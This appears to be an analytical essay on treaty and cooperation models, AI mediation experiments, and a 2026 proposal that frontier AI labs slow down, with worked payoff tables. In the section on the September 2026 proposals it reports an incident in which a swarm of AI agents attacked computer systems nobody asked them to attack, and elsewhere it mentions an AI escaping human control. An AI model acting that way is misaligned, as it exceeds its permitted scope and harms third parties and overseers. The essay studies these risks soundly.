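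Heitzig and colleagues suggest that countries could also deter violations with smoother promises, under which each country does slightly less when others fall short. Suppose every member reduces its cuts by 1.6% for each country that is missing. The table compares this rule with two fixed thresholds when one country refuses and the other 99 join. If all 100 joined, each would gain 97.5.

| Rule | Gain to the country that refuses | Gain to each of the other 99 | What each of the 99 would gain by ignoring the rule | Most the 99 would pay it to join |
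|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 must join | 0 | 0 | 96.5 | 9,652.5 |
| At least 99 must join | 99 | 96.5 | 0 | 99 |
| Members cut 1.6% less for each missing country | 97.4 | 95.0 | 1.5 | 252 |

The country does slightly better by joining under the third rule, because its refusal makes the others cut less. The others lose 1.5 each by carrying out this threat, instead of 96.5, so they are much more likely to do it. A few accidental refusals would also do limited damage, since if five countries refused, the other 95 would still make 92% of their cuts.

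The 1.6% has to match countries' costs quite closely. A country that paid 2.6 for its cut instead of 2.5 would do better to stay out. A steeper reduction would persuade it to join, but would also cost the others more to carry out. Governments have good reason to exaggerate their costs when negotiating such a rule. An AI broker could help most here if it could estimate those costs from independent data.

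### Binding countries to a mistake

A promise that nobody can break also prevents countries from correcting an error. Suppose the 100 countries bind themselves permanently and the cost of a cut then rises from 2.5 to 120. Each country would lose 20 a year from then on.

Letting countries cancel the deal if all 100 agree is an obvious remedy, but it would undermine the threat that brought them in. If one country refused to cut, all 100 would vote to cancel, because the other 99 could then go ahead with cuts without that country. The 99 would each gain 96.5, and the country that refused would gain 99.

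A fixed expiry date is safer, as long as nobody can bring it forward. Countries could bind themselves for a year at a time and reconsider the terms at each renewal. In the example, a country loses as much from one year without cooperation as it could gain from 65 years of free riding, so a short commitment could be enough to keep everyone in. It would also limit the damage if the AI system enforcing the promises were faulty.

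## What have experiments with AI mediators and negotiators shown?

People have speculated about AI mediators much more than they have tested them, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* points out. The tests described here involved strangers discussing politics, African climate negotiators preparing for talks, simulated regions bargaining over emissions, and language models playing games for points. Each test's relevance to treaties depends largely on whether anyone in it could stay out of a deal and still benefit.

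### The Habermas Machine

The first large test of AI mediation between people used Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments, which involved 5,734 adults in Britain.

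The participants worked in small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the National Health Service. They communicated only through the system, which took about 15 minutes per question:

1. Each person privately wrote a short paragraph giving an opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system kept the drafts that did best in a simulated election.
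3. The group ranked these drafts, and each person wrote a criticism of the winner.
4. The system wrote new drafts that took account of the criticisms, and the group ranked those too.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the AI's. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system could outperform an experienced diplomat. The system did produce statements in seconds, while people needed several minutes.

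The discussions also brought people's views closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share with unanimous views rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among another 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions.

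The AI may not be the only cause of this effect. When groups preferred the human mediator's statement, their views seemed to converge in a similar way. Consulting everyone privately and then proposing a common statement may work whether a person or an AI does it.

The system gave minority views at least proportional weight on average, rather than simply siding with the majority. In divided groups, an average of 29% of members held the minority view, and the first drafts gave that view a weight of 29%. After the criticisms, its weight rose to 36%. People still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

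Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reaching net-zero emissions rose from 75% to 80%, while views on Brexit did not change.

Supporting net zero in the assembly did not affect anyone's taxes or heating bills, which makes the result less relevant to climate treaties than it sounds. A participant who rejected the group's statement saved no money and could not benefit from emissions cuts that others paid for, because there were none. People also had little reason to mislead the mediator, unlike the towns in the earlier example, which could pay less for their bridge by lying about its value. The experiment is good evidence that AI can find wording that people with different opinions will accept, but it did not test whether they would pay for what they had agreed on.

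### African climate negotiators in Bonn

Professional negotiators have used AI to prepare for climate talks. In July 2025 a group from nine African countries met at the UN climate convention's campus in Bonn for a session run by the Centre for Multilateral Negotiations and ComplexChaos, a start-up. ComplexChaos's founders describe the session in the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*.

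Software might ease the workload of small delegations at climate talks. The talks can squeeze more than 120 agenda items into a few days, and delegates face over 100,000 pages of documents. In Bonn, the AI interviewed participants, suggested questions, pointed out perspectives they had overlooked and summarised their positions.

In feedback after the session, 91% of participants reported insights they would otherwise have missed. The founders also report that coordination time fell by 60%, empathy rose by 35%, and participants' sense of others' presence while preparing alone tripled.

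These figures are hard to interpret. The founders do not say how many people took part or how they calculated the 60%, and they report no comparison with a similar group working without AI. They also do not say whether any country changed its position or got a better result in later negotiations. The session may have helped the delegates prepare, but no country had to accept a burdensome obligation.

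*An application of automated mediation to international climate treaty negotiation* adapts mediation software to talks among more than two parties, who can keep most of their preferences hidden from one another. In a simplified example, the software helped partly because it encouraged negotiators to state their assumptions and preferences explicitly. It is meant to help parties already in the talks reach better agreements faster, so the paper doesn't address how to get a reluctant country to join.

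### Simulated regions that can free ride

The climate simulation RICE-N is a harder test, because its regions can benefit from emission cuts made by others. Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025) present the latest version in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*. RICE-N builds on RICE, Nordhaus's model of how regional economies and the climate affect each other. RICE calculates the regions' best choices mathematically, whereas in RICE-N, AI agents learn what to do by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

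Every five simulated years, each region decides how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to import and what tariffs to charge. The more its people consume, the more points it scores. Cutting emissions reduces consumption now, while warming reduces it later by damaging the economy. One neural network makes the decisions for all the regions, using each region's data. Training adjusts the network towards choices that earned more points.

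Before each round of decisions, the regions negotiate under one of two sets of rules. Under Bilateral Negotiation, every region makes an offer to every other, stating how much it will cut and how much the other should cut. A region with several accepted offers must make the largest cut that any of them requires of it.

Under the Basic Club rules, regions propose levels of cuts, and each commits to the highest level it accepts. Regions that commit to the same level form a club, which must charge a minimum tariff on goods from regions that cut less. For example, a club at level 9 charges a tariff of at least 3 on goods from a region at level 7. The idea comes from Nordhaus's climate club and Europe's carbon border charge.

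Zhang and colleagues find that, compared with no negotiation, both sets of rules significantly reduce warming, slightly lower production, and share the costs of cutting emissions more fairly.

Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023) designed the Basic Club for a competition based on an earlier version of RICE-N. They reported temperatures in *AI4GCC* and tested a variant in which members could join a club and then break their promises.

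| Rules | Warming over about a century |
|---|---|
| No negotiation | 4.43°C |
| Basic Club, members can break their promises | 3.20°C |
| Basic Club, members cannot break their promises | 2.09°C |

The club avoided 2.34°C of warming when promises were binding, but only 1.23°C, just over half as much, when members could break them.

The evidence on fairness is mixed. In the variant that allowed cheating, Wozny and colleagues found that regions with less capital paid slightly more for their cuts, and that regions with carbon-intensive economies paid much more. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 result, which compares negotiation with no negotiation. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Zhang and colleagues themselves caution that a uniform border tariff can act as a carbon tax on developing regions unless those regions receive money or technology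 in return.

### Who enforces the cuts?

RICE-N is meant to represent a world without a central authority, but in the competition version the software enforced agreements. Once a region had agreed to a cut, the program removed every smaller cut from the region's options, a technique called action masking. The region therefore could not break its agreement, whereas a government that had ratified the Kyoto Protocol could still emit more than the treaty allowed.

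In another paper, *AI4GCC*, Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023) object that nobody can force states to keep agreements in this way. They argue that a realistic simulation should therefore let other states make violations unattractive.

Action masking can also make a set of rules look successful when the regions have learned nothing. Suppose 27 regions negotiate bilaterally, choose at random among ten levels of cuts, and accept half of all offers. Each region makes 26 offers and receives 26. There is a 93% chance that at least one accepted offer commits a given region to the highest level of cuts, which the program then forces it to make.

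Renting and colleagues found that Bilateral Negotiation did better after a single round of training than after extensive training, probably because trained regions learned to avoid expensive commitments. The team exploited this flaw in its own competition entry by submitting agents that were almost untrained.

They also found that tariffs did not work as a punishment. In one test, they ran the simulation 1,000 times with a region facing a fixed tariff from all the others, and 1,000 times with the region facing none. The tariff made no significant difference to the region's score. In a second test, tariffs did not change the targets' scores but reduced the scores of the regions that imposed them by up to 6.5%. Refusing to trade did not work as a punishment either, because every region scored higher when trade stopped altogether.

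In that version, a region could therefore stay out of a club without being hurt by its tariffs and still benefit from the cooler climate. Regions that pursued their own interests competently should have refused any costly commitment. Clubs formed anyway, which is probably better evidence of imperfect learning than of how governments would behave.

These criticisms concern the version used in the competition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that in the 2025 version, a club enforced by border tariffs sustained itself in the settings tested. That would support Nordhaus's case for tariffs, provided that tariffs now hurt the regions they target.

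Neither set of rules includes a mediator. The AI agents are the parties, so RICE-N mainly tests how different negotiating rules affect them. In 2023, Heitzig and colleagues suggested adding an agent that recommends or plans actions for the regions, which would be closer to an AI broker.

### Language models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues, whose version of the prisoner's dilemma appeared in the previous section, tested mediators. Their April 2026 comparison covers the language models Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and recorded more than 50,000 decisions.

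The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price, and the one who names the lower price earns more.

When the models played only once and had no way to make an agreement, all the recent ones defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games but contributed to the public good only about 20% of the time. Earlier studies had found that models trained to reason were less cooperative than others, but here recent models without that training defected too.

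The researchers then tried several arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. In the table, 0% means the models earned no more than if everyone had defected, and 100% means they earned as much as if everyone had cooperated. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Arrangement | Share of possible gain, all six models | Share after users switch |
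|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners, with a longer record that includes partners' past partners | 23% | – |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's recent games | 32% | – |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a mediator, a contract or repeated play, competition between models made outcomes worse because it eliminated the more cooperative ones. When one of these arrangements was in place, competition eliminated models that defected or misunderstood the rules. Making AI agents better at pursuing their own interests can therefore increase or reduce cooperation, depending on the rules they face.

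Reputation was surprisingly ineffective at getting the models to cooperate. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record at all. More information about past games seemed to confuse them. The newest of the six models came out in late 2025, and stronger models released since then may handle this information better.

### How the mediators and contracts worked

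The models wrote the mediators' rules and the contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted on the proposals, and each player then decided whether to use the winning proposal. A mediator made moves for the players who delegated to it. A contract transferred points between players depending on what they did.

A simple contract can solve the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone defector gets 3 points and the other player gets none. Suppose both players sign a contract that requires a lone defector to give the other player 2 points. A player who cooperates then ends up with 2 points, and a player who defects ends up with 1, whatever the other does.

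The models were fairly good at designing such rules. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, between 80% and 89% of the mediators they proposed gave each player good reason to delegate if the others did. Their mediators were less reliable in the public goods game, but 94% of their contracts for that game made contributing at least as good as free riding, whatever the other players did. These results are encouraging for Forethought's idea of software that helps draft treaties, although a treaty has many more clauses and the parties can't read its payoffs from a table.

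Players could refuse to delegate or sign, and in the public goods game those who refused could still benefit from the others' contributions. This setup is closer to a treaty than the Habermas Machine experiments were, but two features made cooperation much easier than it would be between governments.

Enforcement was perfect because the software made the mediator's moves and transferred the points. A player could decline a contract but couldn't sign it and then withhold the points.

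The group was also very small. Each of the three players started with 1 point and could contribute it to give everyone, including themselves, half a point. If all three contributed, each ended up with 1.5. If one refused and the other two contributed, the refuser got 2 and the others got 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed.

A mediator can therefore threaten to contribute nothing unless all three delegate. If only two do, they lose nothing when it carries out the threat. In the example with 100 countries, the other 99 would each lose 96.5 by contributing nothing.

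The models also justified their decisions differently from people. They mostly wrote about their own gains and what the other players would rationally do, and they almost never mentioned disliking unequal outcomes. This fits the earlier concern that AI delegates might tolerate free riders more than people do. But the researchers had told the models to care only about their own points, and a government could instruct its delegate differently.

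### The missing experiment

In these studies, AI helped people who were present agree on wording, and language models cooperated when software enforced the rules. None tested an AI broker among parties who had to pay for a public good, could benefit from it without joining, and had nobody to enforce their promises. Hong and Lim's laboratory experiment let people stay out of bargaining over a public good, but it had no AI broker.

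A suitable experiment could use the numbers from the example with ten countries. Ten people each receive $10, which they can keep or contribute. Every contribution pays $3 to each of the ten, including those who kept their money. If everyone contributes, each ends up with $30, but a person who keeps the $10 while the other nine contribute ends up with $37.

An AI broker would talk to each person privately, propose deals and report what others had promised. People could ignore the broker, or promise to contribute and then keep the money. For comparison, other groups would have a human mediator or none, because people in such experiments often contribute something even without help.

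Further versions could give the broker more power. The table shows how many people the treaty models predict would contribute in each.

| What the broker can do | Predicted contributors |
|---|---|
| Propose deals and pass on promises | 0 |
| Also hold those who join to the deal that is best for them as a group | 4 |
| Also make the deal depend on all ten joining, but let those who join drop this condition | 4 |
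| Also prevent anyone from dropping the condition | 10 |

Only the first version has no enforcer, so it would be the main test. If groups with an AI broker contributed much more than the other groups, persuasion and reassurance would be having an effect that the models leave out. The researchers would need to record who joined separately from who kept their promises, since a broker might improve one without the other. They should also run several rounds in which everyone can see who kept the money, because goodwill may fade once people notice free riders.

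Groups of three would be too easy a test, for the reason given above, so the experiment should also include groups much larger than ten. In another version, AI delegates could negotiate for the people whose money is at stake, to test whether the delegates accept free riders whom those people would have rejected.

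## Does the race between AI labs fit the treaty models?

The problem facing frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, looks much like that of the polluting countries. All of them might be safer if they all slowed down, but each gains by carrying on while the others wait. In September 2026 the heads of several leading labs said publicly that AI development should slow down. By early December the only public agreement they had signed did not limit the speed of development, although Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks.

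### How labs differ from polluters

| | Countries and the climate | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of players | Nearly 200 | A handful |
| Who suffers the harm | Everyone | Everyone, if AI causes a catastrophe |
| What outsiders gain | They avoid the cost of cuts | They avoid the cost of slowing down, and take customers and a lead from those that do |
| Who can enforce a deal | Nobody above the states | The national government, for labs in its own country |
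| New rivals | Almost never | Within a few years |

A deal should be easier with fewer players. In the earlier example with 100 countries, three members captured 3% of the possible gain. With the same costs and benefits but only five players, three members would capture 60%.

Researchers disagree about who would bear the harm. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) argues that AI risks fall more on individual developers and users than climate risks do. That fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, since its maker may lose customers and lawsuits, so it has its own reason to be careful. The argument doesn't fit an AI system that escapes human control and harms people who never used it.

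A country that stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol mainly saved money, though some factories also moved there. A lab that keeps going while others slow down can win their customers, hire their researchers and reach the next breakthrough first, so it has a reason to race even if slowing down has no other drawback.

Labs in the same country share a government that can set rules and fine whoever breaks them, so they are more like factories on the same river than sovereign states. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may break American antitrust law.

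New competitors also appear much faster than new countries. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and three years later it signed a White House accord alongside Google and OpenAI.

### An example with five labs

Suppose five labs can each slow down or race. A lab that slows down loses 2.5 but gives every lab, including itself, extra safety worth 1. If k labs slow down, each of them gains k − 2.5 and each racer gains k, compared with all five racing. Three labs slowing down is stable, as in the example with 100 countries. Each of the three gains 0.5, and the two racers gain 3 each.

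Now suppose each racer also takes business worth 1 from every lab that slows down. A lab that slows down loses 1 to each of the 5 − k racers, so its net gain is k − 2.5 − (5 − k). A racer gains k from the extra safety and another k from its slower rivals, or 2k in all.

| Labs slowing down | Each slower lab, racers take nothing | Each racer, racers take nothing | Each slower lab, racers take 1 | Each racer, racers take 1 |
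|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 | −5.5 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | −3.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | – | 2.5 | – |

Three labs would now lose by slowing down together, so at least four must slow down. Each of the four gains only 0.5, while the lab that keeps racing gains 8. That lab would gain 2.5 if it joined them, so it would give up 5.5 by joining, compared with 1.5 when racers take nothing.

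An even fiercer race could make a complete agreement stable. If each racer took 2 from every slower lab, four labs slowing down would lose 0.5 each, so they would start racing again as soon as the fifth refused to join. The fifth lab would then gain 2.5 by joining and nothing by refusing. The four labs' threat would be believable because they would be better off carrying it out, unlike ninety-nine countries threatening to resume polluting. The labs could also resume racing quickly, since restarting a training run is much easier than reopening a coal plant.

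The others have to notice in time, though. Suppose these figures are monthly and the slowdown is due to last six months. A lab that complies gains 15 in total, while one that secretly races gains 12 a month until the others find out. Racing therefore gains less than complying if they find out after one month, but more, 24, if they take two. Fast, reliable checking could therefore sustain this deal. Checking would help much less if racers took only 1, because the other four labs would do better to keep slowing down even if they knew that the fifth was racing.

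New rivals also do more damage here than in the climate model. Suppose four of five labs have slowed down, each racing lab takes 1 from each of them, and a sixth lab enters and races. Each of the four loses another 1, which turns its gain of 0.5 into a loss of 0.5. At least five labs must then slow down for slowing down to be worthwhile. In the climate model, three members would still be enough.

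### What race models predict

The formal debate began with "Racing to the Precipice", which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses its level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of them). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The winning team's AI works safely with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

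The teams also differ from polluters in how much they mind losing. The variable e, for enmity, represents this in the model. When e is 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own. When e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that one is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader takes precautions s, the follower can win by taking slightly less than s − Δ. It prefers this to losing if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the value it expects from the leader's victory, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can prevent the challenge by choosing s = Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader takes only 20% of the possible precautions, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and enmity of 0.2, it can take all of them without being challenged.

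Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams, extra enmity and, more surprisingly, extra information can all increase the danger. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, each takes half of the precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%. The danger rises because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that skipping a few precautions could put it in front.

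Han and colleagues model a race over many rounds. Teams that ignore safety move faster, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. When the final prize is large and reckless teams move twice as fast as careful ones, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

| Risk of disaster for a reckless team | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Teams are reckless, and the group as a whole does better that way |
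| 50% to 83% | Teams are reckless, although all would do better by being careful |
| Above 83% | Teams are careful |

Only the middle range has a collective action problem. In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by copying each other's last move, but Han and colleagues find that this makes no difference here, probably because copying a reckless rival afterwards doesn't undo the lead it has already gained.

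Careful teams in this model can also sanction a reckless rival, which slows both teams. When the prize is large, sanctions severe enough to stop both teams make careful behaviour prevail throughout the middle range. But sanctions can hold back development when everyone would benefit from going faster.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines the prize and the shared danger in one model. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

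Gan's model calculates how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Gan measures this as a reduction in cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small. If one rule slowed all three labs together, they would accept a month's delay that removed 0.25%, enough to make up for getting their money later. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, so it would require 0.75%. Because it would also fall behind the other labs, the figure rises to about 8.3%. A lab would therefore refuse a month's delay that removed 5%, although the three together would gain about twenty times what they lost from the delay.

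| Situation in Gan's model | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs follow a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

If only one of the three labs slowed to the common rule's pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

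These numbers describe a scenario. The 75% and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at an assumed speed. If the risk starts at 25%, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%. The model is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the race is, but it gives a clear reason why restraint by one lab might achieve less than hoped.

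Gan's model also allows for leakage, but one lab's restraint may instead lead its rivals to slow down. With three labs, when one holds back slightly, the others speed up if the prize is worth less than three times the rest of a lab's value, and slow down if it is worth more. With five labs, the threshold is fifteen times, so leakage becomes more likely as more labs compete.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if each immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, because no lab could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private. Full publication would also let foreign rivals read the findings.

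### Could the danger itself stop the race?

DeCanio and Fremstad argue that climate change may be a coordination game for great powers. Their argument also applies to AI labs, perhaps more strongly, because a lab can't benefit from winning the race if a catastrophe kills its own staff and customers.

Some race models support this view when the risk is high. In Han and colleagues' model, careful teams prevail when the risk is above 83%. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of disaster. The firms race forever if that risk is low and don't race at all if it is high.

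The risk needed to make a lab prefer slowing down depends on how much it minds a catastrophe. Suppose one lab will win a prize worth 100. If all labs slow down, there is no catastrophe and each has an equal chance of winning. If one races alone, it wins unless its haste causes a catastrophe. The table shows the risk above which a lab would rather slow down with the others than race alone.

| How the lab values a catastrophe | Two labs | Five labs |
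|---|---|---|
| No worse than losing the prize | 50% | 80% |
| As bad as the prize is good | 25% | 40% |
| Nine times as bad as the prize is good | 5% | 8% |

With five labs and the attitude in the last row, a lab that believed racing carried a 10% risk would slow down if it expected the others to. But if another lab were racing, the first might race too, because slowing down would lose the prize without removing much of the danger. The labs would then be in a coordination game, and reassuring each lab that the others would slow down might be enough to make them all do so.

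Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe were 5% to 10%. These estimates cover AI development in general, so the extra risk from one lab's racing is presumably smaller. The coordination view is therefore plausible for people who care far more about survival than about winning, but weak for anyone who considers a catastrophe about as bad as a failed investment.

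It also requires every lab to see the danger in much the same way. If each of five labs has a 20% chance of being run by someone who thinks the risk is negligible, there is a 67% chance that at least one is. A lab may also believe that its own methods are unusually safe, and therefore that its racing is less dangerous than anyone else's.

One leading lab has described its plans in a way that fits a coordination game. An article in Lawfare reports that the lab expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. But this doesn't commit the lab to anything until its rivals act, so a lab in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same.

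### The proposals of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei gave two reasons. AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors since about the summer. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He wanted labs to leave enough time to make each one safe, in three steps:

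1. **Evaluators inside the labs.** Each lab would give independent evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have, so that they could check its safety practices.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

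Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. That step improves checking but leaves the lab free to go as fast as it likes, so it does little harm to the lab's position in the race. Limits on speed, which would do much more harm if adopted alone, were to wait until the other labs joined.

Support for a slowdown came quickly. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both backed it. Altman said that safety measures would be worth their significant costs and that OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours.

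In treaty terms, this was wide support for an agreement that did not yet exist. Nobody had said how much the labs would slow down, so there was no depth to measure and nothing to comply with. A lab that intends to keep racing also has an interest in saying that everyone should slow down, since it gains if it persuades its rivals.

President Trump pushed back. His administration had long favoured light regulation, partly to keep the United States ahead of China. His opposition mattered more than another lab's refusal would have, because only the government could make a limit binding on every American lab. The labs also had financial reasons to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI were both working towards very large public share offerings, though OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work.

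### The antitrust dispute

Amodei wrote in his essay that some conversations between labs about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or new legislation, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

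On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. The alleged slowdown could harm people who pay for subscriptions, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements. It treats Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's decision not to wait as a sign of intent. It does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. A slowdown could make everyone safer and still give subscribers a worse product for their money, just as a climate treaty can protect the atmosphere and still raise electricity bills.

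Whether such an agreement is legal depends partly on how a court would examine it. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of prosecution may deter even useful cooperation, such as joint safety testing. Another article in Lawfare suggests that the authorities could issue guidance promising to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

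An agreed pause is harder to defend under antitrust law than joint testing, because its purpose is to restrict what competitors develop. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether the law should make an exception. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that courts and agencies could lawfully offset harm to competition with unrelated benefits such as safety.

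Legal risk is a transaction cost, and potentially a large one here, since the plaintiffs are asking for triple damages. But it does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because three of the labs had been talking for weeks without a waiver, and any lab could legally have slowed down by itself.

### Would a pact protect the leading labs?

Critics saw the proposal as a way for the leading labs to keep their lead. According to Huamani and Chan, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful labs in one country would set the limits for everybody, protected by an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

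Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said that regulation could either favor big companies or restrain them, depending on the rules. He added that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow the frontier companies down.

The treaty models suggest this conflict is difficult to avoid. If a pact limits only the leading labs, smaller ones can keep going at full speed and catch up, which is a form of leakage. Binding the smaller labs too stops the leakage but makes it harder for them to compete. In the example above, the entry of a sixth lab turned four labs' small gain into a loss. Those four would want to restrain the newcomer whether they cared about safety, profit or both, so their support for a rule is little evidence of their motives.

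Gan's model makes the conflict worse because, in the model, the chance of catastrophe is lower with two labs than with three. A company could use that result to defend almost any barrier to new competitors. The model does not count what customers would lose if only two labs remained.

One reasonable response is to take control of the rules away from the labs. Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a reason not to let the labs police themselves, but it supports the legal limits that Amodei says he wants.

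### What the labs had done by December

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that its controls work, hire an outside auditor, and set up a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It contains no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

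*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the "constitution" as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that President Trump also backed building more data centres.

The audits could still do some good. Gan models what would happen if they led every lab to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%. The labs respond by racing faster, increasing the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited the labs' speed.

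Anthropic went further on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and began moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, given that American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart".

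Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked Congress to impose a speed limit of this kind on all frontier labs, along with risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the labs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days. Anthropic therefore promised to wait, on its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as it wanted the law to require of everyone, which is the kind of gap the treaty models predict.

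The table compares these steps with the law that Amodei proposes.

| Step | Participation | Depth | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Five labs and Nvidia | Controls and audits, but no limit on speed | Little, because members can race too |
| Anthropic's delay and waiting period | One lab | At least six weeks, and 14 days for each new frontier model | Rivals can use the time to catch up |
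| Proposed federal law | All frontier labs under American law | A wait of 60 to 90 days, among other rules | Development could shift to labs abroad |

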